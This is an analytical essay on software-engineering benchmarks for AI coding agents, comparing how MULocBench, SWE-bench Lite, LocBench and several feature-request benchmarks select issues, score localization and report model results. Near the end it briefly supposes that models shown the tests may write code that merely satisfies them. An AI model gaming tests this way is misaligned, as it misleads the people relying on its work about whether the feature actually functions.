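None of these documentation edits affect scores on Lite, where an agent can resolve every issue without editing the manual. LocBench has a similar limitation because Chen and colleagues exclude documents and comments from the locations an agent has to find. Its 56 issues with documentation changes therefore don't test whether the agent can find the right page.

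MULocBench counts documentation files as correct answers, but its 24% figure combines issues where a developer had to rewrite a page with issues where the user needed to read one. The SponsorBlock question appears to be the second kind. Finding the right page in such cases is useful work for an agent, but it doesn't involve editing the file.

### Are the comment-resolved issues the user-induced ones?

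In MULocBench, comments resolved 321 issues, and 321 issues have a user-induced cause. Zhang and colleagues report both counts but don't connect them. If these are the same issues, requiring a pull request or commit excludes all the user-induced issues in this sample and no others.

The matching totals don't establish that the 321 user-induced issues are the same as the 321 issues with neither a pull request link nor a commit link, since two groups of that size could have no issue in common. *MULocBench* lists the fields needed to check, which are a pull request link, a commit link, and an analysis that includes the cause of the issue. The two groups are the same if every user-induced issue lacks both links. The overlap remains unconfirmed, though two unrelated counts of this size would be unlikely to match exactly.

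The PyTorch crash is a reason to doubt that the comment-resolved issues are exactly the user-induced ones. Its listed cause is an implementation bug, but the fix belonged in InterHand2.6M, so PyTorch's maintainers had nothing to merge. If a comment resolved it, at least one comment-resolved issue isn't user-induced, and because the two totals are equal, at least one user-induced issue must have led to a pull request or commit. The Deep-Live-Cam issue may be another exception, since the user got the program working by editing the project's code, and people don't usually correct their own mistakes that way.

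If the groups do turn out to be identical, it could be because user mistakes in these projects never lead to a change, or because the labellers treated the absence of a change as a sign that the user was at fault. In the second case, the zeros for user-induced problems in Lite and LocBench would follow from the labelling, and would add nothing to the fact that both benchmarks require a pull request.

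Those zeros cover 850 issues, so even without a perfect match, user-induced problems must be rare among issues resolved by pull requests that change Python code. They may be more common among issues resolved by pull requests in general. For example, when a misleading manual causes a mistake, the maintainers may correct the manual in a pull request that both benchmarks would exclude because it changes no code.

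At least 256 of MULocBench's 321 user-induced problems involve a file in the project rather than only users' own files, since just 65 of the benchmark's issues have no in-project location. That file may be a settings file that users should edit in their own copy, or a page that explains what they did wrong. A benchmark could include most of these problems without access to users' computers.

### How realistic is MULocBench's own mix?

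Zhang and colleagues say that MULocBench represents real-world issue resolution more faithfully than the two earlier benchmarks. It includes work that those benchmarks lack, but the share of the dataset which that work makes up is less reliable evidence of how common it is in practice.

First, the choice of projects affects the mix of issues. SWE-bench drew its projects from a list of the most downloaded Python packages, which favours libraries that programmers build on. Selecting by GitHub stars, as MULocBench does, also brings in applications that people install and run, such as Fooocus and Deep-Live-Cam. These applications probably attract more beginners, and so more questions and configuration problems. The 29% share of user-induced issues is therefore not a good estimate for a company's internal library.

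The filtering matters more, because it removed 89% of the sampled issues and did not treat all kinds of issue the same way. A pull request or commit always shows which files changed, but a comment counts only if it makes the location clear. A comment such as "reinstall your graphics driver" would not count, even if it solved the problem. This probably lowers the shares of usage questions and out-of-project fixes.

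Usage questions make up 11% of the 1,100 issues that remain, but their share of the original 10,000 could have been different. If about 1,000 of the 8,900 discarded issues were usage questions, the original share would also be 11%. If 3,000 were, it would be 31%. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many issues each filter removed or what kinds they were.

MULocBench has only 23 third-party and 24 runtime issues, too few to measure agents' performance on either type precisely. If an agent found the right file in half the third-party cases, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. The samples show that such issues occur, but they are too small to rank two agents reliably.

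An independent study gives some check on the issue types. *Characterizing Issue Management in Runtime Systems* (Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues, 2023) examined 34 projects that develop runtime systems, which let programs in languages such as Java or JavaScript run on different machines. From the projects' 117,789 issues, the researchers drew a random sample of 383, with at least one from each project, and the first author sorted them into ten types by the reason someone had raised them. The sample included open issues and didn't require a known location, so it avoids the filters that make MULocBench's shares uncertain.

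The ten types don't correspond exactly to MULocBench's four, but they can be paired roughly.

| MULocBench issue type | Nearest types in the runtime study | Runtime study | MULocBench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement request | Enhancement | 24% | 25% | 13% |
| Usage question | Question | 10% | 11% | 0% |
| Execution failure | Test failure, runtime error, build issue, memory issue | 41% | 40% | 41% |
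| Unexpected result | Bug, performance issue | 18% | 24% | 46% |
| No close match | Documentation issue, other | 7% | – | – |

The first two rows are the most useful because the definitions are close. Sampling error in the runtime study is about 4 percentage points for enhancements and 3 for questions, so its shares are consistent with MULocBench's but not with Lite's (13% and 0%) or LocBench's (38% and 0%). Tamanna and colleagues also found that, among the labels people had attached to issues across all the projects, "question" was the second most common after "bug". By either study's standard, the absence of questions from Lite and LocBench is a real gap.

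The close match on execution failures means much less, because it depends on counting 61 test failures. Many of those were reported by automated nightly or weekly builds, which is different from a user reporting a crash. Runtime errors and build issues alone make up 20% of the sample, with 39 issues each, and build issues include failed installations. If trackers for Python projects are even roughly similar, SWE-bench's installation rule removes a substantial kind of work that is not visible under the label "execution failure".

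Only 2.35% of the runtime issues are complaints about documentation, while 23.5% of MULocBench's issues involve documentation files. These figures are easy to misread when compared, because the first is based on what people reported and the second on which files mattered to the resolution. A new feature that came with a new manual page would count only towards the second.

The runtime study also has weaknesses. One person did the labelling, nearly half of the issues in the 34 projects come from Microsoft's .NET runtime, and few of the projects resemble the popular Python applications in MULocBench. The agreement on questions could be partly coincidence, if beginners ask more of them in MULocBench's projects and the location filter removes the extra ones.

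About 83% of the runtime issues in the study were closed. If the proportion is similar in MULocBench's Python projects, keeping only closed issues would have left more than 8,000 of the original 10,000. The requirements for a confirmed resolution and a clear location would then have removed most of those.

Tamanna and colleagues chose to record why people raised issues rather than what caused them, and they didn't record which files mattered to the resolution. Their results therefore can't confirm that 29% of issues are user-induced or that 6% have no location inside the project. Both figures come only from MULocBench, and are based on the 11% of sampled issues that passed its filters.

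## MULocBench's localization tests: whether the missing categories explain lower scores

Zhang and colleagues also tested localization methods on MULocBench, where scores were far lower than on SWE-bench Lite. LocAgent, built by Chen and colleagues, put every relevant file in its top five for 35.2% of MULocBench issues, compared with 94.2% on Lite. The mix of issue types explains almost none of this gap, and the two tests differ in more than coverage. Zhang and colleagues, however, conclude that current methods don't generalize well to more varied issues, which would mean that Lite's narrow coverage had inflated the earlier scores.

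### Agents on Python code

Most localization tools handle only Python code inside the project. For their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues therefore removed all other locations from the reference answers, which left 842 issues. They compared four methods:

- BM25, a keyword-search formula, ranks files by the words they share with the issue and gives rare words more weight.
- Agentless follows fixed steps, in which a language model picks files and then narrows its choice to classes and functions.
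- LocAgent maps the project as a graph of which pieces of code contain, import, call or inherit from which others, and a model searches the graph with tools.
- OpenHands is a general coding agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

The last three ran with two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini (July) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (October).

| Method | Model | File Acc@1 | File Acc@5 | Class Acc@5 | Function Acc@5 |
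|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Agentless | GPT-4o mini | 10.2% | 18.6% | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Agentless | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.2% | 23.9% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| LocAgent | GPT-4o mini | 11.7% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| LocAgent | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.5% | 35.2% | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 24.1% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

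LocAgent beat OpenHands at the file level by about 14 issues, too few to rank one above the other. The choice of model mattered much more, since LocAgent's score more than doubled when Haiku replaced GPT-4o mini.

The BM25 row looks wrong. Its file-level score is the same for one guess as for five, though four more guesses should raise it at least a little. Perhaps the program submitted only one file per issue. *LARGER* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports BM25 scores on MULocBench of 10.6% for one guess and 24.5% for five, so 24.5% is probably the better figure for five guesses.

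LocAgent with Haiku scored highest on usage questions, at 54%, followed by execution failures at 41%. It scored around 30% on both unexpected results and enhancement requests. By cause, it scored 38% on user-induced problems, 35% on implementation bugs and 29% on design deficiencies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people asking usage questions describe their issues more concretely. Selection may also raise the usage score, because questions answered only in the manual have no Python location and were excluded from this experiment.

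### Prompts on the full benchmark

The second experiment covered all 1,100 issues, including those whose answers lie in documentation, settings or files outside the project. Zhang and colleagues gave the same two models five kinds of prompt. They used no agents, and the models had to answer without opening any files.

| Prompt | What the model received | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
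| Closed-book | The issue alone | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| Project structure | The issue and the project's file tree | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Location hint | The same, plus the location scope and file category of the answer, with other categories cut from the tree | 22.3% | 32.5% |
| Two-stage, project structure | The file tree, then the class and function names in the files it had picked | 14.9% | 23.3% |
| Two-stage, location hint | The same two stages, with the hint | 17.3% | 24.9% |

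These are file-level Acc@5 scores. At the function level, no prompt got above 13.1%.

The best score, 32.5%, depends on a hint that reveals part of the answer, such as that the fix will be in a documentation file. People reporting a problem usually can't provide this hint. Without it, the best score is 27.0%. With Haiku, two-stage prompts scored 4 to 8 points lower than single-stage prompts that started from the same information, so how a prompt divides the work can matter as much as the hint.

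Zhang and colleagues report the same order of issue types as in the first experiment. With the location hint, usage questions reached 40%, execution failures 28%, and the other two types about 20%. The order may be right, but the scores can't be, because their average weighted by the number of issues of each type is about 25%, when it should be 32.5%. The scores by cause (33% for user-induced problems, 23% for bugs, 20% for design deficiencies) also average about 25%. That is close to the 24.9% for the two-stage version of the hint, so the breakdown may come from that prompt instead.

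The breakdowns by location scope and file category give the best file-level score that any prompt reached.

| Location scope | Best Acc@5 | File category | Best Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-project | 34% | Code | 41% |
| User-authored | 25% | Configuration | 30% |
| Runtime | about 10% | Test | 29% |
| Third-party | 0% | Documentation | 22% |
| | | Asset | 20% |

The 41% for code comes from the project-structure prompt, which scored only 27.0% overall. Since 81% of the issues involve code files, finding every relevant file in 41% of those would have given the prompt an overall score of at least 33%. The 41% must therefore measure something easier. Zhang and colleagues most likely scored each file category separately, so that an issue needing a code file and a manual page counted as a success for code once the model had named the code file.

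On that reading, also requiring tests, documentation and configuration files lowered this prompt's score by about 14 points. This is the best evidence in either experiment that narrow coverage raises localization scores. It doesn't help explain LocAgent's 35.2%, though, because Zhang and colleagues had already removed documentation and configuration files from that test.

The 25% for user-authored files is suspect. Zhang and colleagues report zero for these files on every other metric, including F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that named the right files in a quarter of cases would score above zero on F1. Perhaps the scoring program automatically counted an issue as a success when its answer contained no file name, since a user's own file may have no known path. *MULocBench* has a separate field for user-authored locations, so anyone with the models' answers could check this.

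The zero for third-party files is weak evidence that models can't find them. It comes from 23 issues, and a method with a true success rate of 10% would still score zero on that many about 9% of the time. The prompts also made success very unlikely, because the only file tree they included was that of the project where the user had filed the issue. For the PyTorch crash, the model would have had to come up with `common/nets/module.py` in InterHand2.6M from the issue text and its memory. Even the prompt with a hint to look for a third-party file included only PyTorch's tree. A developer would look at the other project, and an agent with a terminal and internet access could too.

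Runtime files are at a similar disadvantage, because a file like Fooocus's `config.txt` doesn't exist until somebody runs the program. A 10 per cent success rate on the 24 runtime issues amounts to two or three successes.

### Giving MULocBench the issue types of Lite

If Lite's mix of issue types had inflated LocAgent's score, then giving MULocBench the same mix should bring most of the score back. Weighting LocAgent's success rates for execution failures, unexpected results and enhancement requests by Lite's shares gives:

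0.41 × 41% + 0.46 × 30% + 0.13 × 30% ≈ 34.5%

The actual score was 35.2%, so changing the mix makes almost no difference. Reweighting by cause, using Lite's mix of 77% implementation bugs and 23% design deficiencies, gives a similar score of about 33.6%. More exact figures would not make the missing categories explain the lower scores, because Lite has no usage questions and any weighting of the other three types gives an average between about 30% and 41%.

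Including the categories that Lite lacks raised LocAgent's score on MULocBench rather than lowering it, because LocAgent did better than its average on usage questions and user-induced problems.

Reweighting assumes that an execution failure on Lite is about as hard as one on MULocBench. That is clearly false for these results, because the scores differ within issue types. LocAgent missed only 16 of the Lite tasks that Chen and colleagues gave it. Even if all 16 were execution failures, it would have succeeded on more than 80% of Lite's execution failures, compared with 41% of MULocBench's.

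LocBench provides a second check, since fewer than half its issues are bug reports. LocAgent scored 83.4% there, 11 points lower than on Lite with the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the methods they tested generally did worse on feature requests, security issues and performance issues than on bug reports, so a benchmark full of bug reports probably raises their scores a little. But LocBench also has different projects, newer bug reports, and fixes that span up to five Python files, so the 11-point drop is the net effect of these differences and the mix of issue types.

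### Two models called Claude 3.5

Both papers label their model "Claude-3.5", but Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Zhang and colleagues used Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. The fall from 94.2% to 35.2% therefore reflects a change of model as well as benchmark. The choice of model can matter a lot, since OpenHands scored 90.2% on Lite with Sonnet and 73.7% with GPT-4o.

(Chen and colleagues also left out 26 of Lite's 300 tasks, because the fixes didn't modify any existing function. This matters less. If LocAgent had failed all 26, it would still have scored 86%.)

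BM25 avoids this problem because it uses no language model. Chen and colleagues found that it scored 61.7% on Lite, while Hu and colleagues found that it scored 24.5% on MULocBench. The two teams may have set it up differently, but Hu and colleagues also ran it on LocBench, where it scored 49.3%, about twice its MULocBench score. Something about MULocBench therefore makes it harder even for a method that only counts words.

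Results from 2026 help to separate the effect of the model from that of the benchmark. In May, Hu and colleagues tested a range of agents on LocBench and MULocBench, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their own system, LARGER, uses a map of the code to add related files to an agent's keyword search results. In July, *MM-IssueLoc* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for OpenHands with GPT-5.2 on Lite. In the table, the Sonnet scores and BM25's Lite score are from Chen and colleagues, the Haiku scores from Zhang and colleagues, the GPT-5.2 score on Lite from Zhan and colleagues, and the rest from Hu and colleagues. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

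| System | Model | Lite | LocBench | MULocBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 61.7% | 49.3% | 24.5% |
| LocAgent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.2% | 83.4% | – |
| LocAgent | Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | – | 35.2% |
| LocAgent | GPT-5.2 | – | 65.3% | 25.7% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% | 79.8% | – |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | – | 33.5% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 67.5% | 43.7% |
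| Codex | GPT-5.2 | – | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 75.2% | 54.9% |
| LARGER | GPT-5.2 | – | 87.0% | 55.7% |

OpenHands's scores on the two benchmarks are 51 points apart when it uses GPT-5.2 on both, compared with 57 points when it uses Sonnet on one and Haiku on the other. Using different models therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

But the 51 points are probably an overestimate. Hu and colleagues' setup seems to have lowered the older agents' scores, since OpenHands did worse on LocBench with GPT-5.2 than with Sonnet, a much older model. They also list all 1,100 issues, whereas Zhang and colleagues limited their agents to Python code. That may be why LocAgent, which indexes only Python files, scored lower on MULocBench with GPT-5.2 than with Haiku.

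Newer systems have nevertheless raised the best MULocBench score from 35.2% in September 2025 to 55.7% in May 2026, or to 60.0% when Hu and colleagues chose LARGER's settings separately for each project based on the results. Lite leaves much less room for improvement. *FastCode* (2026) reports that its system, running Gemini 3 Flash, names the right file as its first choice in 86.1% of Lite's tasks, and *SHERLOC* (2026) reports 84.3% with the open model Qwen3-235B.

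### How many files the agent has to find

Acc@5 is harder to meet when a fix involves more files, and MULocBench, unlike Lite and LocBench, doesn't limit how many files a fix can involve. If an agent had an 80% chance of finding each relevant file, independently of the others, it would succeed on 80% of one-file issues, 51% of three-file issues and 33% of five-file issues, even though it searches equally well in each case.

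Hu and colleagues also report Recall@5, which gives partial credit by measuring the share of relevant files that appear in the top five. Codex scores 24 points lower on MULocBench than on LocBench by Acc@5, but 18 points lower by Recall@5. For Claude Code, the gap is 20 points by Acc@5 and 17 by Recall@5. All-or-nothing scoring thus accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap between these two benchmarks. It probably accounts for a larger share of the gap between Lite and MULocBench, since Lite has only one-file fixes.

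Scoring rules can also make comparisons between papers misleading. *SkillLens* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a file-level "accuracy@5" of 72.5% for Codex with GPT-5.2 on part of MULocBench, far above the 50.0% that Hu and colleagues found. But its accuracy@1 equals its precision@1 in every row, as would happen if one correct file counted as a success however many others the agent missed. The results also show how spread out the answers are. The agent's first guess was relevant in 58.9% of issues, but Recall@1 was only 31.8%, so a correct first guess covered about half the relevant files on average, whereas on Lite it would cover all of them.

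Zhan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on file counts, though from a different benchmark, MM-IssueLoc. It contains 652 issues with screenshots or other images, and its difficulty labels depend on how many files the fix changed. OpenHands with GPT-5.2 found all the changed files within its top ten for 83.1% of the easy issues and 2.8% of the hard ones. Its overall Acc@5 was 39.0%, close to the MULocBench scores. The images had little effect on the score, which fell by only 0.3 points when they were removed.

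The lower scores may partly reflect which files counted as correct answers. MM-IssueLoc's reference answers are the files edited in the developers' pull request. For Lite, Zhan and colleagues used the gold patches, which exclude tests. They prompted OpenHands to prefer source files over tests and documentation unless the issue clearly pointed to them. If test files remained in the MM-IssueLoc answers, an agent that followed this advice would fail many issues even after finding the faulty code. The same could have happened in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, since they describe removing JavaScript, documentation and configuration files from the answers but don't mention Python test files.

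Fixes that span several files are also harder to write. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three tools running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, and all three resolved fewer issues when the human fix changed more than one file. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In its results, 49 of 61 successful repairs changed a single file, while 15 of 25 failures on patches the models had not seen needed changes to more than one file.

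### Familiar projects

Models may also do well on Lite because they know its 12 projects from training. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested whether models could name the file to fix from the issue text alone. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) gives their top results as 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that familiarity helps. Even outside the benchmark, though, a model can often guess a path from clues in the issue, such as an error message that names a module.

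Zhang and colleagues' closed-book prompt is nearly the same test, and Haiku scored 20.0% on it. This score doesn't show that Haiku knew MULocBench's projects less well than Lite's. MULocBench's projects are among the most popular on GitHub, so they were surely in Haiku's training data too, and Acc@5 again required every relevant file.

Familiarity with the projects is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores. BM25 isn't trained, so it can't remember projects, but its score still fell by more than half. MM-IssueLoc's 652 issues come from 608 projects, at most 12 of which can be in Lite, yet OpenHands did well there when the fix touched few files. No one in these studies ran the same model on one-file Python issues from both sets of projects, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much the choice of projects matters.

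A lower localization score may not mean a similar drop in issues resolved. Chen and colleagues gave the locations found by Agentless and by LocAgent to the same patch-writing method on SWE-bench Lite, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. Acc@5 was 58.4% for Agentless and 73.4% for LocAgent, but the share of issues resolved at the first attempt rose only from 26.3% to 27.9% with LocAgent's locations. With ten attempts, it rose from 33.6% to 37.6%. MULocBench has no tests to run, so it can't measure how many of its issues an agent could resolve.

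## FEA-Bench, NoCode-bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench: testing feature requests

Feature requests are the easiest underrepresented kind of work to score, because developers can write unit tests for a new function but not for a corrected manual page. Since March 2025, four teams have published benchmarks that contain only feature tasks. Models score far lower on them than on SWE-bench Verified, but the new tasks also need far more code, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether adding features is harder than fixing bugs. Researchers also disagree on how many feature requests the older benchmarks contain.

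### Counting the feature requests

The Amazon analysis of Verified that Brand and Denain cite comes from *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025). A language model read each issue with its gold patch and chose a category, such as bug fix, feature request or refactoring. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel Verified and label 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, but showed it only the problem statement. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering eight kinds of work, provides a third count by also labelling 2,480 tasks from five existing benchmarks. The table adds the two counts for Lite by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

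| Who labelled | Benchmark | Bugs | Features | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues | SWE-bench | 75.5% | 18.4% | 6.1% |
| Rashid and colleagues | Verified | 87.2% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Verified | 86.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | 56.5% | 43.2% | 0.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Lite | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lite | 87% | 13% | 0% |
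| Xu and colleagues | Verified, Pro and three others | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two labellings of Verified agree more than their feature shares of 9% and 14% suggest. Rashid and colleagues count 436 bug fixes, 43 features, 20 refactorings and one miscellaneous task, while Kim and colleagues count 432 bug fixes and 68 features. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 no refactoring category, only "other", which it used for two refactorings in Pro and for nothing in Verified. Most of the difference in feature shares may therefore be requests to reorganise code. Labelling errors could also explain it. Kim and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-5.4's labels against human judgment and found 95% of them correct. A 5% error rate on 500 tasks is 25 tasks, the same as the difference between 43 and 68.

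The figure from Xu and colleagues is much harder to accept. Their 2,480 tasks include all of Verified and the same 731 Pro tasks, and Kim and colleagues found 384 feature requests across the two sets. The figure also contradicts Xu and colleagues' own comparison of benchmarks, which lists four task types for Pro. A result of exactly 100% suggests that they labeled each benchmark as a whole instead of judging each task, although they describe the work as annotation.

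*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts feature requests at 18–22% of SWE-bench. This may not be an independent count, because the ends of the range match two figures from Rashid and colleagues: 18.4% for SWE-bench and 21.9% for SWE-PolyBench's own tasks.

### When a bug report asks for a feature

Researchers had trouble separating bugs from features long before they used language models to do it. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) checked more than 7,000 issue reports from five Java projects by hand. About a third of the reports filed as bugs needed something other than a bug fix, such as a new feature, a documentation update or a refactoring.

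Feature requests can be hard to distinguish from bug reports, as one of Kim and colleagues' examples shows. Django's `makemigrations` command writes files that describe changes to a database. A user asked for it to stop writing them when run with the `--check` option. Kim and colleagues classify this as a feature request, but someone who expected `--check` only to run a check would surely have called it a bug.

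The disagreement over Verified seems to stem more from the list of available categories than from misfiled reports. If misfiled reports were the main cause, seeing the gold patch should have led labellers to classify some apparent bugs as features. But Rashid and colleagues, who showed the patch, found fewer features than Kim and colleagues, who didn't. Herzig and colleagues' finding fits Lite better, where Zhang and colleagues traced at least 28 of the 260 reported crashes and wrong results (11%) to design deficiencies. That share is well below a third, perhaps because requiring a merged fix with a test had already removed many doubtful reports.

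Whichever labelling is right, features are a small minority in Verified. SWE-PolyBench suggests that this is largely due to the selection rules, not the choice of Python. Its 2,110 tasks come from 21 Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python projects that are not in SWE-bench. Of these tasks, 75% are bug fixes and 22% are features, close to the shares in SWE-bench. Rashid and colleagues kept SWE-bench's rules on linked issues, test changes and fail-to-pass tests. They also dropped pull requests whose tests depend on newly created files, because an agent could put correct code in a file with a different name. They had to select deliberately for a broader mix, in a subset of 500 tasks with 37% features and 12% refactoring.

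### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has a much larger share of feature requests than either of its predecessors. Its tasks come from larger projects in four languages, and the reference solutions change about four files on average. It handles the naming problem by adding information to the issue. Every task lists requirements describing the behaviour that the tests will check, and some also include an interface, with details such as the names and inputs of the functions that the tests will call. This lets the benchmark keep tasks whose tests call a new function.

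Pro also makes it possible to estimate how well a recent model handles features. If the 80.3% that Jiang and colleagues report in their survey for agents built on Claude Fable 5 is for the 731 tasks that Kim and colleagues labelled, it means 587 solved tasks. Only 415 of the 731 are not feature requests, so the agents must have solved at least 172 of the 316 features, or 54%, even if they solved everything else. (OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken applies here too.)

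Kim and colleagues scored seven models from several companies separately on bugs and features, using 381 tasks from Verified and Pro. When given the original problem statements, every model did worse on features, by between 9 points (Qwen3.7 Plus) and 17 points (Claude Haiku 4.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro led in both categories, resolving 59.4% of the bugs and 48.3% of the features, while Haiku and MiniMax M3 had the two lowest scores in both. The order of the other four models differed between categories, but their scores were too close for the order to mean much.

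These gaps don't isolate how much harder features are than bugs. The reference solutions for the features changed 187 lines on average, versus 82 for the bugs. In Kim and colleagues' starting pool, 82% of the features came from Pro but only 49% of the bugs did, so part of the gap may come from the difference between Pro and Verified.

### How to test something that has no name yet

SWE-bench's naming rule would exclude a request to save a table as a spreadsheet if the developers' test called a new function by name, say `export_csv`. The four feature benchmarks use different methods to keep such tasks without penalising agents for failing to guess a name.

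| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of each task | What the agent learns about new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | A pull request that adds functions or classes | Their signatures and descriptions |
| NoCode-bench | 634 | A documentation change for a new feature | Names in the documentation, with an optional list of the rest |
| FeatBench | 156 | A pull request that only edits existing functions | Nothing, since it adds no functions |
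| FeatureBench | 200 | Working code that the builders deleted | Signatures, import paths and expected behaviour |

*Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026) emphasises that feature tasks also differ from bug fixes because a feature request contains no explicit sign of a fault. The `kernS` report gave an error message that led almost straight to the broken function, whereas someone adding a spreadsheet export has to decide where it belongs.

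*FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended SWE-bench's pipeline to 83 Python projects. It compared the code before and after each pull request to find new functions and classes, and kept the pull request only if these made up more than a quarter of the changed lines. GPT-4o then used the pull request descriptions to reject those whose main purpose wasn't a new feature. The model under test receives the request and the signatures of the new functions and classes. The fuller version of the prompt also includes descriptions of those functions and classes.

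That removes some of the design work, but the model still has to connect the new code to the existing code. The average solution changes 129 lines, of which 87 are in the new functions and classes and about 41 are elsewhere in the project.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score in the original tests, 10.5%, and GPT-4o's best was 6.1%. These scores are a poor guide to coding agents in 2026, partly because the models are old and partly because Li and colleagues gave each model one prompt containing selected files and accepted one answer, so it couldn't search the project, run the code or correct a mistake. They conclude that features are harder than bug fixes, but they didn't run the same models on bug fixes under the same conditions. Their clearest finding is that R1 did worse on tasks that add more functions. It resolved 19% of the tasks that add one function, 8% of those that add two and 5%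 of those that add three or more.

**NoCode-bench.** In *Doc2Feat-Bench*, the new name for NoCode-bench, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the agent a documentation change instead of an issue, and the agent has to write code to match it. Documentation often describes a new feature from the user's side before anyone has looked at the code. The researchers collected 3,263 pull requests that developers had listed as features or enhancements in the release notes of ten of SWE-bench's 12 projects. Of these, 1,571 changed code, tests and documentation together, and 634 had a test that went from failing to passing.

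Using the developers' own release notes avoids much, but not all, of the labelling dispute. Two of the researchers later examined the tasks that annotators had found unclear, and about a fifth were internal changes with no new function for users. One was a scikit-learn entry about a method that had become faster.

To handle missing names, Jiang, Deng and colleagues list the names that appear for the first time in both the new code and the new tests, then remove any that the documentation already mentions. In the spreadsheet example, `export_csv` would be on the list if the manual mentioned only "a spreadsheet export". Benchmark users can choose whether to give the agent this list. In 276 of the benchmark's 634 tasks (44%), the tests at first stop with the kind of missing-name error that led SWE-bench's builders to exclude tasks.

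Human screening reduced a sample of 238 tasks to a verified set of 114. The most common fault was documentation too brief to work from, such as a one-line note that scikit-learn's `Birch` now accepts `n_clusters=None`, without explaining what the setting should do. Filtering raised the scores, as it had with SWE-bench. Using Agentless, DeepSeek-R1 resolved 14.8% of the full set and 25.4% of the verified set, and the other three models tested on both sets also did better on the verified tasks.

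The best result on the verified set is 37.7%, for Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, which scores 69.6% on SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands drops further, from 70.4% to 25.4%, but part of that drop is unrelated to designing features. Only 68% of Claude's attempts produced a patch that the evaluation program could apply, compared with 92% of Qwen's. Among those patches, the success rates are closer, at 37% for Claude and 41% for Qwen. Jiang, Deng and colleagues found that OpenHands runs often exceeded the amount of text a model can process at once, which left patches empty or unfinished. With Agentless, which limits how much text the model receives, Claude and Qwen both scored 28.1%.

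**FeatBench** avoids the naming problem by accepting only pull requests that neither add nor delete a function. A language model rewrites each pull request's description as a feature request, leaving out hints about the implementation. The tasks test changes to what existing functions do, which is a common kind of enhancement. None of them require a new function, so FeatBench can't show whether an agent would design a sensible one.

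**FeatureBench.** Zhou and colleagues didn't look for pull requests at all, because developers often build a feature over several of them. They worked backwards from tests instead:

1. They chose a test file for the feature, along with five other test files for functions that had to keep working.
2. They ran all the tests and recorded which functions called which others.
3. A language model picked out the functions that the chosen file was meant to test, and a program followed the recorded calls outwards from those functions.
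4. The program deleted the functions it reached, except any that the other five files also used.
5. They checked that the chosen tests now failed, that the others still passed, and that restoring the code made everything pass.

The agent receives a description, assembled from the deleted code, of what to write and what to name it. The benchmark contains 200 such tasks from 24 Python projects. In most, the agent restores a feature to an existing project, but in the harder ones it has to build the feature without seeing the project's code.

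Zhou and colleagues report top scores of 12.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex in Codex and 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. FeatureBench's *Feature-Oriented Agentic Coding Benchmark* page presents these scores as a baseline. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may well do better. Opus 4.5 scores 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified but resolved 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses.

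Strict scoring partly explains these low numbers. The agents passed a little over 40% of the fail-to-pass tests in an average task, but a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Tasks set in existing projects have about 63 fail-to-pass tests on average. If an agent had a 99% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 63 only 53% of the time, compared with 91% for the nine in an average SWE-bench task. Real failures are less independent, since Opus 4.5's most common error, referring to a name that didn't exist, can make many tests fail at once.

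Zhou and colleagues also let two models see the tests for a random subset of 30 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro went from 3 solved tasks to 18, and GPT-5.1-Codex went from 6 to 19. So the models could write most of this code when they had a precise target and a way to check their work, though they could also have written code that satisfied the tests and little else. The higher scores are probably more relevant to a team that writes its tests before asking an agent for a feature.

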